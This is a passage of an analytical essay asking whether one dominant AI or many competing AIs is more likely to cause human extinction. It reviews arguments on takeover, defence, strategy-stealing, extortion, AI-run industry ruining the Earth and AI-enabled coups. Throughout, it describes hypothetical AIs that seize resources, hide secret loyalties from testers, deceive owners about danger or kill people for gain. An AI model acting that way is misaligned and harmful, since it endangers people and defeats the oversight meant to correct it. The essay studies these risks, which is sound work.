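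Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings by then. He guesses that better air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate infection alerts would cut it by a factor of three, and even a crude boost to the immune system would cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that to one at most, and the outbreak would stop growing.

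These defences don't have to work perfectly. An AI that already has a strong position has a lot to lose, so Buterin expects it not to attack if there is a good chance that the attack would even partly fail.

Buterin gives three conditions for success. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also lack enough control over information to persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not be met and is more hopeful about the other two. He expects software to become very hard to break into once developers can use the same bug-finding AIs as attackers. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this means the defender finds nearly all the flaws.

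Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, meaning he would protect potential victims instead of stopping every attacker. That makes sense against a virus, but it doesn't help much against factories. In the scenario, factories cover the prairies before the attack begins, and Buterin concentrates on the attack. Indoor air filters, for example, wouldn't protect crops. Only something like a sealed habitat would protect people from unlimited industry, so keeping the outdoors habitable requires someone to stop the polluters.

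Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better when it is an option, but says that sometimes it isn't and that each threat must be judged separately. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can go through life in body armour. He thinks it might be all right for weaker AIs to have bad goals as long as the most powerful ones at any given time have good goals. If so, the friendly AIs' total share matters less than whether they include the strongest ones. Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. He says France could make its power grid unhackable and still lose to a robot army built by the world's largest economies.

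Buterin himself thinks defence is unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead. This is part of why he objects to deliberately building a single dominant AI and hoping its goals are good, because nobody will be able to resist it if they turn out to be bad.

### How far behind is too far?

Kokotajlo expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, and he fears that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. In the comments on his post, the researcher Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lag seems fine, because building up physical industry and taking over the world would take years.

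Part of the disagreement could be about how fast industry grows. In the earlier model of a race, if industry doubles once a year, a friendly AI that is six months behind an otherwise equal rival gets 41% of the total, which would probably be enough to hold its own territory. If industry doubles once a month, the friendly AI gets 1.5%. It could still feed everyone in habitats with that, but it couldn't resist a determined attack.

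The model covers only industry, and a lead in research could matter more. An AI six months ahead may have thought of weapons that its rival has never considered. An interview with Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast includes an extreme case in which whoever makes a sudden discovery, such as a way to multiply computing power by a hundred, finds all the other improvements first and takes over everything. In that case, a friendly minority would have no time to install anything.

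Another doubt is whether anyone will build the defences. Commenting on the same post, Yudkowsky asks where he can find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it in advance. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that protective technology will arrive on time. But a friendly AI with its own industry wouldn't have to wait for a government or a customer to order the filters, so his example weakens the case for relying on human foresight more than the case for relying on friendly AIs.

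### Do friendly AIs lose ground by spending on defence?

Friendly AIs can't use the same resources both to protect people and to grow. How far they fall behind their rivals depends on whether protection takes a fixed amount of resources or an amount that must increase as their rivals grow.

Suppose a friendly AI and an equal rival both start out doubling every year, but protecting people makes the friendly one grow 10% more slowly. After twelve years, its share of their combined industry has fallen from 50% to 30%. If protection slows it by only 1%, it still has 48%. Policing the whole planet could take 10% or more of the friendly AI's resources every year, since the police force has to grow as fast as the industry it polices. The resources needed for habitats are closer to fixed. They are a noticeable share of a small economy, but after the friendly AI's industry has doubled twelve times,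 that share is 4,096 times smaller.

Every AI also has to defend its own factories, whether or not it is friendly to humans. If a friendly AI puts a human habitat inside those defences, it needs few additional resources to protect the people there, and only those additional resources put the AI at a disadvantage to unfriendly rivals.

How much any AI must spend on arms depends on the balance between attack and defence. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army can deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to keep the peace, and the wars are large when peace fails. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small,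 so the states are somewhat better off than when the advantage is moderate.

Friendly AIs would do best if defenders had a strong advantage, because they could protect habitats with little spending and would lose hardly any ground. However, they would also have the least chance of shutting down polluters by force. If attackers had a strong advantage instead, the comparison with states would hold less well. A short war may do little harm to a state that survives it, but one successful attack on the only habitat would end humanity.

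### Could friendly AIs copy their rivals?

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a more general reason for thinking that friendly parties need not lose influence to an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would win them a similar amount of "flexible influence". If this holds, friendly parties that start with 10% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 10%. The name comes from a game theory proof that in some games the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use the same strategy and an extra move never hurts.

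Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument, and much of the discussion is about where it fails. People who care less about the distant future will invest less in it and end up with less influence, though he thinks this gives hostile AIs only a one-time advantage. He also worries that people will hand their resources to an AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai adds that humans may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that respects its users' wishes may also act on their mistakes, which hostile AIs can exploit.

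Keeping people alive is another exception, and the most important one for this question. If the winning strategy is to cover the Earth with factories as fast as possible, a friendly AI can copy it only by building just as many factories. It would keep its share of resources but help make the planet uninhabitable. The AI could decide later how to use its influence, but people need food and breathable air in the meantime.

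A friendly AI could get around this problem by using the same strategy as its rivals and racing just as hard, but setting aside a fraction of a percent of its resources for indoor human habitats. It could perhaps restore the Earth once the race was over. This seems the most realistic plan for a minority that can't reach any agreement with the others, but the friendly AIs would help ruin the planet for as long as the race lasted.

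### Paying the others to hold back

Payment looks much more promising if restraint is cheap. Suppose a friendly party owns 1% of all resources, and keeping the Earth habitable would cost the others a billionth of theirs. The friendly party can compensate them in full with about a ten-millionth of what it owns. In general, a party with a share *s* can pay the others to give up a fraction *c* of what they have if

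*s* > *c* × (1 − *s*)

so a party with 1% can afford any restraint that costs the others up to about 1%.

Competition between large rivals changes how much a friendly party must offer one of them to pause. Suppose the friendly party holds 1% of all resources and two rivals hold 49.5% each, with industry doubling every year. If one rival stops building for a month and the other doesn't, the one that stops loses about 2.9% of its share, or 1.4 percentage points of the total. The friendly party couldn't make up for that loss even by handing over everything it owns.

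If both rivals pause, they lose only about one part in 60 billion between them, and the friendly party could compensate them for that nearly 600 million times over. It could not compensate one rival for pausing alone. Even with a joint pause, each rival could accept the compensation and keep building in secret. If the friendly party promised everything it has, half to each rival, on condition that both pause for the whole month, each would receive 0.5% of all resources for keeping its word but could gain 1.4% by cheating.

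Inspection helps more than a larger payment would. If inspectors catch any cheating within a day, and the other rival then resumes building, the cheater gains only about 0.05%. The friendly party could outbid that with a tenth of its wealth. Without inspectors, it would need to own nearly 3% of everything and be ready to give away its whole share.

AIs might be good at this kind of agreement. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes AI assistants that would search for deals, negotiate the terms and help enforce them, which could make it practical to reach agreements that are now too much trouble. It also discusses programs that can read each other's code. If two AIs can each check how the other will act, they may cooperate where it would otherwise be too risky. But an AI might be able to show its rival one set of code and run another, so somebody would still have to inspect the machines.

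Humans acting alone would be in a weak position to make such deals. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argues that people can't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence or even check its compliance, and that any tools it gave them to do so would be unreliable. Davidson is more hopeful because humans can make promises through legal institutions that they have reasons to uphold, while AIs plotting to break the law can't. A friendly AI would help with Ruthenis's problem because it could check compliance itself.

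If the agreement held, even a party with 1% could keep the whole Earth habitable. Greenblatt puts the delay from preserving the Earth at three years at most, and in a joint pause of that length the others would lose less than a billionth of what they could eventually have. Such a small minority could not save the outdoors by force or with habitats.

### The danger of rewarding threats

If a friendly AI is known to give up resources to keep Earth habitable, other AIs have a reason to threaten Earth's habitability. Suppose the friendly AI owns 1% of all resources and would give up half of that to save humanity. An AI that would lose only a billionth of all resources by leaving Earth habitable could demand 0.5%, five million times its actual loss. Others could then build factories they don't need, or stockpile a potent greenhouse gas, just to get resources in exchange for stopping.

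A human-friendly AI could defend against extortion by firmly committing to compensate other AIs for real losses but never give in to threats. An AI that expects to gain nothing from a threat has no reason to make one. But the friendly AI would have to distinguish real losses from threats, and a rival can claim that it always intended to do what it is threatening. The policy also works only if rivals believe it, and they may test it. The friendly AI would then have to choose between giving in and letting the rival carry out its threat, which could cause human extinction.

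Strategy-stealing fails here too, because a hostile AI can threaten humans, whom the friendly AI wants to protect and who are very easy to kill. The friendly AI can threaten its rivals' factories in return, but the rivals may be able to rebuild those in a few months, while an extinct species would be much harder to bring back.

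## Would competing AIs keep humans alive for what they produce?

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because they make things it wants. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, works out when it would, and directly compares rival AIs with a single ruling AI. He borrows his reasoning from research on bandits and autocrats, who also have to decide how much to take from people too weak to stop them.

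Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and whose goal is, say, to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position one step at a time.

### From courts to captivity

At first, governments can still punish the AI for stealing, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI trades instead of stealing if it expects punishment, and it expects punishment only if punishing it costs people less than tolerating the theft. If a theft does $20 million of damage and punishing it would cost $30 million, the AI will expect people not to punish it.

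Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Each AI can steal only in its own area, and people can move. If an AI takes everything, people leave and it loses the zinc they would have produced. It can instead "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

Thompson then supposes that people can't escape by moving to a rival AI, either because one AI rules everywhere or because the rivals collude. The ruler could still take everything, but people who have just lost everything have little reason to make more zinc next year, so a patient ruler taxes them instead. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who said that a ruler who expects to collect from everyone for years has an "encompassing interest" in their prosperity, because it loses income when they become poorer. Such a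 ruler might even limit its own power. If people make 100 tonnes of zinc and the AI takes 40, but a believable cap of 35% would lead them to make 120, the cap raises the AI's income to 42 tonnes.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no stake in what people make later. People can produce only what they need, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40. The AI pays in advance if waiting for the delivery reduces the zinc's value to it by no more than a fifth. Otherwise it ignores people, who survive but stay poor.

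Thompson concludes that people do worse at each step, so they are better off with rival AIs than with a monopolist. The worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Rivals and a monopolist in numbers

The condition for restraint has the same form in both worlds. Let *S* be what the AI gets in a year by taking everything, *T* what it gets in a year by skimming or taxing, and *s* what it gets in each year after a theft. Let *δ* be the value to the AI of a tonne of zinc next year, as a fraction of the value of a tonne now. Skimming or taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore holds back if

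*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

The first case is rival AIs, with invented numbers. People in one AI's area produce 100 tonnes a year, and the AI can take all of it or only 40 tonnes. If it takes everything, most people leave, and it gets only 10 tonnes a year from then on. It takes only 40 if *δ* is at least 60/90, or 67%.

Now suppose the AI has no rivals. People can't leave, but a theft discourages them so much that they make only 30 tonnes a year afterwards, all of which the AI takes. The AI taxes them if *δ* is at least 60/70, or about 86%. The table gives the value of each choice to the AI, in tonnes of zinc today.

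| *δ* | Skimming or taxing | Stealing, with rivals | Stealing, with no rivals | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 110 | 130 | steals in both worlds |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 220 | skims if it has rivals, steals if it has none |
| 90% | 400 | 190 | 370 | holds back in both worlds |

Rivals make the AI more restrained here because I assumed that it loses more when people leave than when they become discouraged. If moving were so hard that the AI with rivals still got 35 tonnes a year after a theft, it would skim only if *δ* were at least 92%, and the monopolist would be more restrained. Thompson's model doesn't show which case is more likely.

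He expects AIs to be patient, since a digital mind has no natural lifespan. But even an immortal AI has reason to prefer resources now if its industry is growing. If that industry doubles every year, a tonne of zinc now can do as much for it as two tonnes next year. *δ* is then 50%, and the AI steals in both worlds unless human output grows about as fast. If the industry grows 2% a year, *δ* is about 98% and the AI doesn't steal in either world.

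### Do people really do worse at each step?

Thompson's payoffs only partly support his ranking. A patient AI takes the same amount from people whether it has rivals or not. Rivals help when the AI is impatient, because people lose everything once and then move to an AI that takes less. Under an impatient monopolist, they lose everything every year. Thompson suggests that the new AI might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. Having many rivals would therefore help people little if all of them were equally greedy and short-sighted.

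The last case doesn't fit the ranking if the AI is patient enough to pay in advance, because people then get their best possible payoff, the same as when governments could punish theft. Thompson's example of an AI with only one chance to steal also describes a world of many AIs, none of which has a secure claim to the zinc. An AI that expects a neighbour to seize its people next year has good reason to take everything now. So competition may cause the short-sightedness that Thompson treats as a separate danger in his model. His argument for having rival AIs is strongest if each one holds its territory securely and people can move between territories.

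### What if the AI can build something better?

The model's most serious gap is that it gives the AI no way to replace people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI will stop trading with people and take them apart once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones it doesn't have to pay. He thinks cows have survived largely because we can't yet rearrange their parts into something more useful. He suggests that if laboratories learn to grow meat well, cow numbers might collapse as horse numbers did after the car.

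Suppose the AI in the example above can also replace the people with machines. It takes the year's 100 tonnes, spends 200 tonnes' worth on clearing the land and building machines there, and then gets 60 tonnes a year from the machines instead of 40 from the people. With *δ* at 90%, this is worth 440 tonnes today, compared with 400 for skimming or taxing. Replacement is the better choice whenever *δ* is above 87.5%. Unlike in Thompson's model, where patience protects people, a more patient AI is more dangerous to them here because it is more willing to invest in replacing them. Moving to a rival won't help people if the rival can build the same machines.

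Thompson's best answer, given in a footnote, is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI may be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it would leave the zinc to people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns. By specialising and trading, the more productive country cuts its work from 26 hours to 25, and the less productive one cuts its work from 50 to 45.

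He then points out that this arithmetic assumes the workers will exist regardless, and leaves out the land and sunlight that keep them alive, which an AI could use for something else. A person would be worth feeding for their work alone only if they did more for the AI than machines could with the 20 kilowatts it takes to grow that person's food indoors. That is enough power to run about twenty of today's most powerful AI chips.

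*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that trade is sure to benefit both sides only if each can refuse it and live on its own, which horses never could. This condition matters less for Thompson's monopolist, which takes by force anyway. Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but he argues it would give them food, healthcare and education if that made them produce more. An owner has that incentive only while its workers are worth more than whatever could replace them.

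### Work that pays too little to live on

Some economists expect human work to keep its value. Tabarrok argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people, unlike horses, are far from perfect substitutes for the machines that compete with them, so they can specialise and trade. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In this model, computing power goes first to the work that growth depends on, and people may keep some of the rest. He suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" because the computing power is more useful elsewhere, such as in mastering fusion energy (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

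But in Restrepo's model, wages end up tied to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which may not be enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns, and notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a case in which AI only matches average human skill and nobody loses their job, but wages still fall by 30% for specialists and by 46% for the people who coordinate them.

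In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) warns that wages could eventually fall too low to keep people alive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites him as giving a chance of roughly 33% that this happens within 20 years, and 67% within a century. People who own land or shares in AI companies could survive low wages, but the AIs Thompson describes can take that property.

Humanity could avoid extinction, though, even if not everyone were worth feeding. *On comparative advantage and AGI* cites Our World in Data figures showing that the number of horses has fallen by 40% worldwide since 1890, and by 90% in Europe. Horses haven't died out because people are fond of them. An AI that isn't fond of anyone might still keep a small group of people alive for other reasons. A commenter on Soares's post mentions that people could be valuable for science and trade, and that an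 AI might be uncertain how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

This seems the best reply to the replacement objection. By the earlier figures, feeding ten thousand people in shelters would take only 200 megawatts, so an AI might keep them alive even if it had only a slight use for them. A lone AI would lose less by sheltering them, but with several AIs, it is more likely that at least one would have some use for them.

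### When there is nowhere to move

Thompson also applies his model to pollution, which he treats as a kind of theft. Governments can punish an AI for polluting if they are strong enough. A patient monopolist will keep pollution at a sustainable level, since people in a ruined environment produce less for it to tax. He doesn't extend this analysis to rival AIs, and doing so would be hard for global damage such as climate change, because people can't escape it by moving to another AI's territory.

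The idea of an encompassing interest favours a single AI over competing ones. Suppose five AIs each take 40 tonnes of zinc a year from people in their own areas, 200 in total. Each could gain 10 tonnes a year by running a dirty factory, but every dirty factory harms people everywhere and reduces the total that can be taken by 40. A single AI that owned all five areas would gain 10 tonnes from a factory and lose 40, so it wouldn't run one. Each of the five rivals gains 10 tonnes from its own factory and loses only 8, because the other four bear the rest of the loss. If all five therefore run factories, each ends up with 10 tonnes a year instead of 40, and people have nothing left for the AIs to take.

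The monopolist's restraint would probably not last either, because it depends on human output being a large part of the economy, which it would be only while AI-run industry was still too small to ruin the Earth. Suppose that this industry starts out the size of today's economy, that its energy use grows with it, and that human output stays the same. After nine doublings, its waste heat alone could warm the planet by 6 °C, and it would produce about 500 times as much as people do. One more doubling would add another 500 times human output, so a ruler that wanted only output would sacrifice everything people make to get it.

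Thompson separately suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, they could bribe it to stop. He argues that the worse the damage is, the more reason people have to find the money, provided that the deal costs little enough to define and enforce. They would have to pay early. A lone AI whose industry doubles every year would normally end a year with twice the industry it started with. If people gave it half of their output that year, while its industry was still only as productive as they were, it would end with 2.5 times as much as it started with. That is a head start of nearly four months, more than the month that Christiano thinks it would lose by keeping the Earth livable.

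But people would have to do their part of this deal years before the AI had to slow down, and they would have no way to make it do its part. In Thompson's last case, people can make the AI go first because they control what it wants.

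## How does the comparison depend on whom the AIs serve?

Whether one dominant AI is deadlier than many competing AIs depends a good deal on whom the AIs serve. They might obey their owners, obey a small ruling group, serve humanity at large, or serve no human at all. An AI that obeys people who want to live will keep those people alive even if they produce nothing.

### AIs that serve no human

If AIs serve nobody, a patient ruling AI needs to care only slightly about people to spare them. Competing AIs need a stronger motive to do so, but there are more chances that one of them will protect humanity. If one protector is enough, extinction is about equally likely with one AI or many when concern for people is as common as Greenblatt guesses, and more likely with one AI when such concern is rare.

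Barnett thinks human wages may well fall too low to live on, but he doesn't expect AIs to kill people for their property. In an online debate, he argued that trying to take over the world is risky, and that AIs could become far richer than humans just by selling their work. Humans would be too weak to threaten them. AIs would also own property, and stealing from humans would weaken the laws that protect their own. Barnett compares this to how well-run societies treat people over 80. Taking their savings would be easy, but everyone else would worry that they could be next. AIs would face the same risk, because newer models will overtake them.

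Barnett makes clear that this argument applies only to competing AIs. A single dominant AI has no rivals and doesn't need courts to protect what it owns. If he is right, a world of many AIs is safer, at least from deliberate killing.

Another participant in the debate replied that humans would eventually have nothing to trade and no leverage. He thought that in similar situations between human groups, the weaker side had usually done badly, even when the stronger side was divided. Barnett answered that people would live on capital and on pensions set up in advance, as many retired people do now.

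Pollution is a more serious problem for his view, because an AI can ruin the Earth even if it has no reason to kill anyone. Property law stops an AI from seizing a farm, but not from buying the farm or heating the air above it. Suppose farming outdoors has become impossible and growing each person's food takes 20 kilowatts of electricity, as assumed earlier. That is about 175,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost nearly $9,000 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than most people now live on. Most people could then starve while the rich survived, even if everyone's property were secure.

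Governments could make polluters pay, and AIs that value stable laws might accept that. But Barnett's argument gives them a reason to respect existing property, not to accept new limits on their growth.

### AIs that obey their owners

In the Production Web, Critch's story of automated firms that make the Earth uninhabitable, the companies have human shareholders and boards. Christiano asked Critch at what point in the story a company's AI acts against those people's interest in staying alive. If the AI serves its shareholders, it will compete as hard as any other AI but use the proceeds for them. When food and oxygen run short, it should work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. It should also tell the board what is happening, since a joint halt would be better for every company's owners.

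Critch answered that AIs can serve their owners more or less well, and that competition can reduce how well they do so. At first, a company's AI meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to do without them. The AI may even warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a board that kept them alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

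Christiano says that an AI that pleases its owners from day to day while knowingly leading them to their deaths clearly doesn't serve them. I think he is right about what "serve" means, so such an AI belongs with those that serve no human. But Critch's example also includes boards that hear the warning and carry on. In that case the AIs are obedient, and the failure is in how the owners deal with one another.

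Two owners have more reason to keep to a joint pause in industrial growth than a hundred do. If two equal rivals' industries double every year, a company that pauses for a month while the other carries on loses about 3% of its share of their combined industry. Owners whose lives are at stake should accept a far larger loss than that, so neither of two owners gains by breaking a joint pause if the Earth would then become uninhabitable. With a hundred owners, each causes only 1% of the pollution and may reasonably think that its own restraint changes nothing, so they need an agreement with inspections, or a government.

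Carl Shulman, who took part in the same exchange, expects governments to manage this. The leading powers already regulate companies, and invade small countries, over threats much less serious than human extinction. AIs that serve governments honestly would warn them of the danger, and a few large powers could then force everyone else to slow down. Critch is less confident. He imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges in one culture and makes it richer and stronger, so the other culture copies the group. The change at each step is too small to make the leaders negotiate.

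Christiano doubts that caring about people is much of a handicap. If the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, he estimates your share of the economy will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, your share falls by only about 31%.

An owner with an obedient AI doesn't need a habitable Earth, which makes human extinction less likely but puts most people in more danger. Producing food for a hundred people in a shelter takes 2 megawatts, which any company in a race of this kind could easily supply. Owners might therefore tolerate devastation outside, because they and their families would be safe from it. If 1% of humanity owned all the AIs, 80 million people would have AIs working to keep them alive, and everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity.

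With a single dominant AI, there is no race, and whoever owns it decides what happens to everyone else.

### Owners who accept humanity's replacement

Critch argued in 2024 that obedient AIs could still end humanity if some of the people giving the orders don't mind. He uses the word "successionism" for accepting that machines will replace humanity, and expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate this replacement as the economy stops serving humans. Those people would gain power in the process, until they too died and AI systems replaced them.

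Few of them would need to hate humanity. Some might care only about their own goals because they expect to die anyway. Others might be focused on a short-term goal, and Critch compares them to oil executives who ignore global warming. He also describes people who see AIs as humanity's children, who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, or who might find it beautiful to give way to an AI they love. They could work together despite having different motives.

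His evidence is thin. He estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and perhaps as many as 10%. But someone who says in conversation that humanity perhaps doesn't deserve to survive may not be willing to let their own children suffocate. AI developers are also a small and unusual group, although they have more influence over AI than most people.

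The economic part of the argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of industry. Mining, materials, property, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight are needed to build and maintain machines, and together they could sustain themselves without people. Other industries, such as healthcare, farming, education, entertainment and environmental care, serve humans but not machines. Critch fears that the first kind will grow while the second shrinks, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

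Critch's remedy is to keep the human industries large and politically powerful. A profitable healthcare industry needs living patients, and would lobby for laws that keep them alive. Critch has an interest in this argument, as a founder of a healthcare company. One critic asked how humans could maintain such laws without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that to survive, people must almost by definition keep some power over the economy. Another critic doubted that keeping people in charge of healthcare would help if AI-run industries had already taken all the resources.

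### Could so small a share prevail?

Suppose the people who accept replacement own a share *s* of all industry and reinvest everything, while everyone else's industry grows more slowly by a fraction *f* because they spend something on humans. The minority overtakes the rest after

log₂((1 − *s*) / *s*) / *f*

doublings of its own industry. With 5% at the start, that is 42 doublings if the others grow 10% more slowly. Humanity's energy use would reach the whole output of the Sun after about 44, so the minority would barely win before growth slowed anyway. If the others grow only half as fast, the minority overtakes them in 8.5 doublings.

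The majority could plausibly grow half as fast as the minority at the start, because people now consume roughly three quarters of what they produce. But if people kept their consumption at today's level, it would be only about 5% of output after the economy had doubled four times. The minority would therefore find it difficult to outgrow the majority unless it got most of its advantage early.

However, the minority could ruin the planet without owning most of the industry, if it kept growing until its own waste heat was enough. The table shows how long that would take and how soon the minority would hold more than a quarter of all industry. After that point, the rest could no longer shut it down by force, if attackers need three times the defenders' strength and military strength is proportional to industry.

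| Minority's share at the start | Doublings until it holds a quarter, if others grow half as fast | Doublings until it holds a quarter, if others grow 10% more slowly | Doublings until its waste heat alone causes a moist greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 19 |
| 5% | 5 | 27 | 16 |
| 10% | 3 | 16 | 15 |

If its industry doubled every year, a minority with 1% of industry could make the Earth uninhabitable in 19 years, even if nobody else's industry grew. In that case, the majority could stop it by force only during about the first five years. The majority would have about ten years if its industry grew half as fast as the minority's, and longer if it grew only 10% more slowly. A small minority can win only if the majority doesn't act in time.

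One commenter on Critch's argument pointed out that nearly all economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose human extinction. These people might still fail to act. The commenter was less worried that they wouldn't support preventing extinction than that they wouldn't agree it was coming. Honest AI advisers could help them reach agreement. But an owner who accepts extinction can order their AI to argue that the factories are harmless, and the AI will obey.

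The share of people who accept AIs replacing humans is also a poor guide to how much power they have. If only 5% of people accept it, but they include the heads of two of the five largest AI companies, they start out controlling far more than a quarter of the AI industry.

The number of owners matters in the same way as the number of AIs. If each owner has a 5% chance of accepting replacement, a single owner of a dominant AI accepts it 5% of the time, while at least one of a hundred independent owners accepts it 99.4% of the time. The hundred would almost certainly include someone willing to ruin the Earth, but also dozens who will order their AIs to build shelters. A single owner who would tolerate extinction still might not cause it, because someone with no rivals gives up almost nothing by letting people live. That owner would have to want humans gone, or not care enough to order the AI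 to save them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People can lose control even if no AI's owner wants humanity replaced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they can't function without them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AIs do the work, fight the wars and generate the tax revenue, these institutions have much less reason to serve people.

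States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less. But even a dictator with oil needs human soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. An AI security force could remove that limit, and might predict protests and stop them before they started.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, obedient AIs don't solve this problem, because institutions can drift away from human interests even when each AI does what it is asked. Remedies can also make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone, people who lose their jobs won't starve, but they will depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

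Competition drives much of the process, as in the Production Web, and it affects countries as well as companies. A country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. A single AI with one owner would face no such pressure, although its owner would need other people even less. People are therefore likely to lose power either way, but with many AIs they could lose it without anyone deciding that they should.

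The implications for extinction are less clear. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials. They say only that the loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". They base this partly on the substantial resources that human flourishing takes, but survival takes far fewer.

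The figures for growing food indoors show how large the gap is. Suppose people permanently kept as much power as humanity uses today, about 20 terawatts, while AIs took everything else, including the farmland. People could grow enough food indoors for one billion, and the other seven billion would die. Ten thousand people would need only a hundred-thousandth of that power, so people would have to lose nearly everything before economic pressure alone killed the last of them.

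Kulveit and colleagues warn that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power, citing the English landed aristocracy, whom entrepreneurs overtook in the industrial revolution. This is a good example of relative disempowerment, because the aristocrats lost much of their influence but didn't starve.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a similar scenario as a flowchart that ends with people out of work and unable to afford what they need to survive. It classes this risk as unintentional and as involving many AIs. A person who can't afford food may die, but the flowchart doesn't show that everyone would be in that position at once.

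These accounts also assume that AI keeps advancing while people lose power, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises in gradual scenarios. AI might stop advancing if millions of people who could no longer afford food attacked data centres or brought down governments. The objection is strongest early on, while soldiers and police are still human.

### A small group in command

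Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person, or a few, could use advanced AI to take control of a country. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. AIs could replace all of them and obey only the leader. The report also describes how AIs could be secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve everyone, and how a few people could get exclusive use of AIs far better at hacking, weapons design and strategy than anyone else's.

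In one of its scenarios, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. Outside testers can't detect this loyalty because their AIs are weaker. The army buys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher if one AI project is far ahead than if several are equally capable, though still serious with several. Whoever staged a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could go on to control the rest of the world. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. These are good arguments for several AIs if the aim is to prevent a dictatorship.

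The report is about loss of power, not extinction. It warns of "atrocities" and of rulers who might stay in power indefinitely, with AIs pursuing the rulers' goals far into the future. Both would be terrible, but a dictator who wants to live has a reason to prevent extinction, and most dictators want other people around. Rulers with no rivals could keep the Earth habitable with a tiny share of their resources. Extinction would require a ruler who wanted humanity to end, or one who let everyone else die and left no descendants.

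Several rival groups would be more dangerous for the population than one. Suppose two juntas each control half the world's AIs and neither needs its citizens. A junta that would happily spend a billionth of the world's resources on its citizens might still refuse to take a 3% loss by pausing alone for a month to protect their farmland. Each junta would still build shelters for its own members, so a race between them could kill nearly everyone without causing extinction.

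### AIs that serve humanity at large

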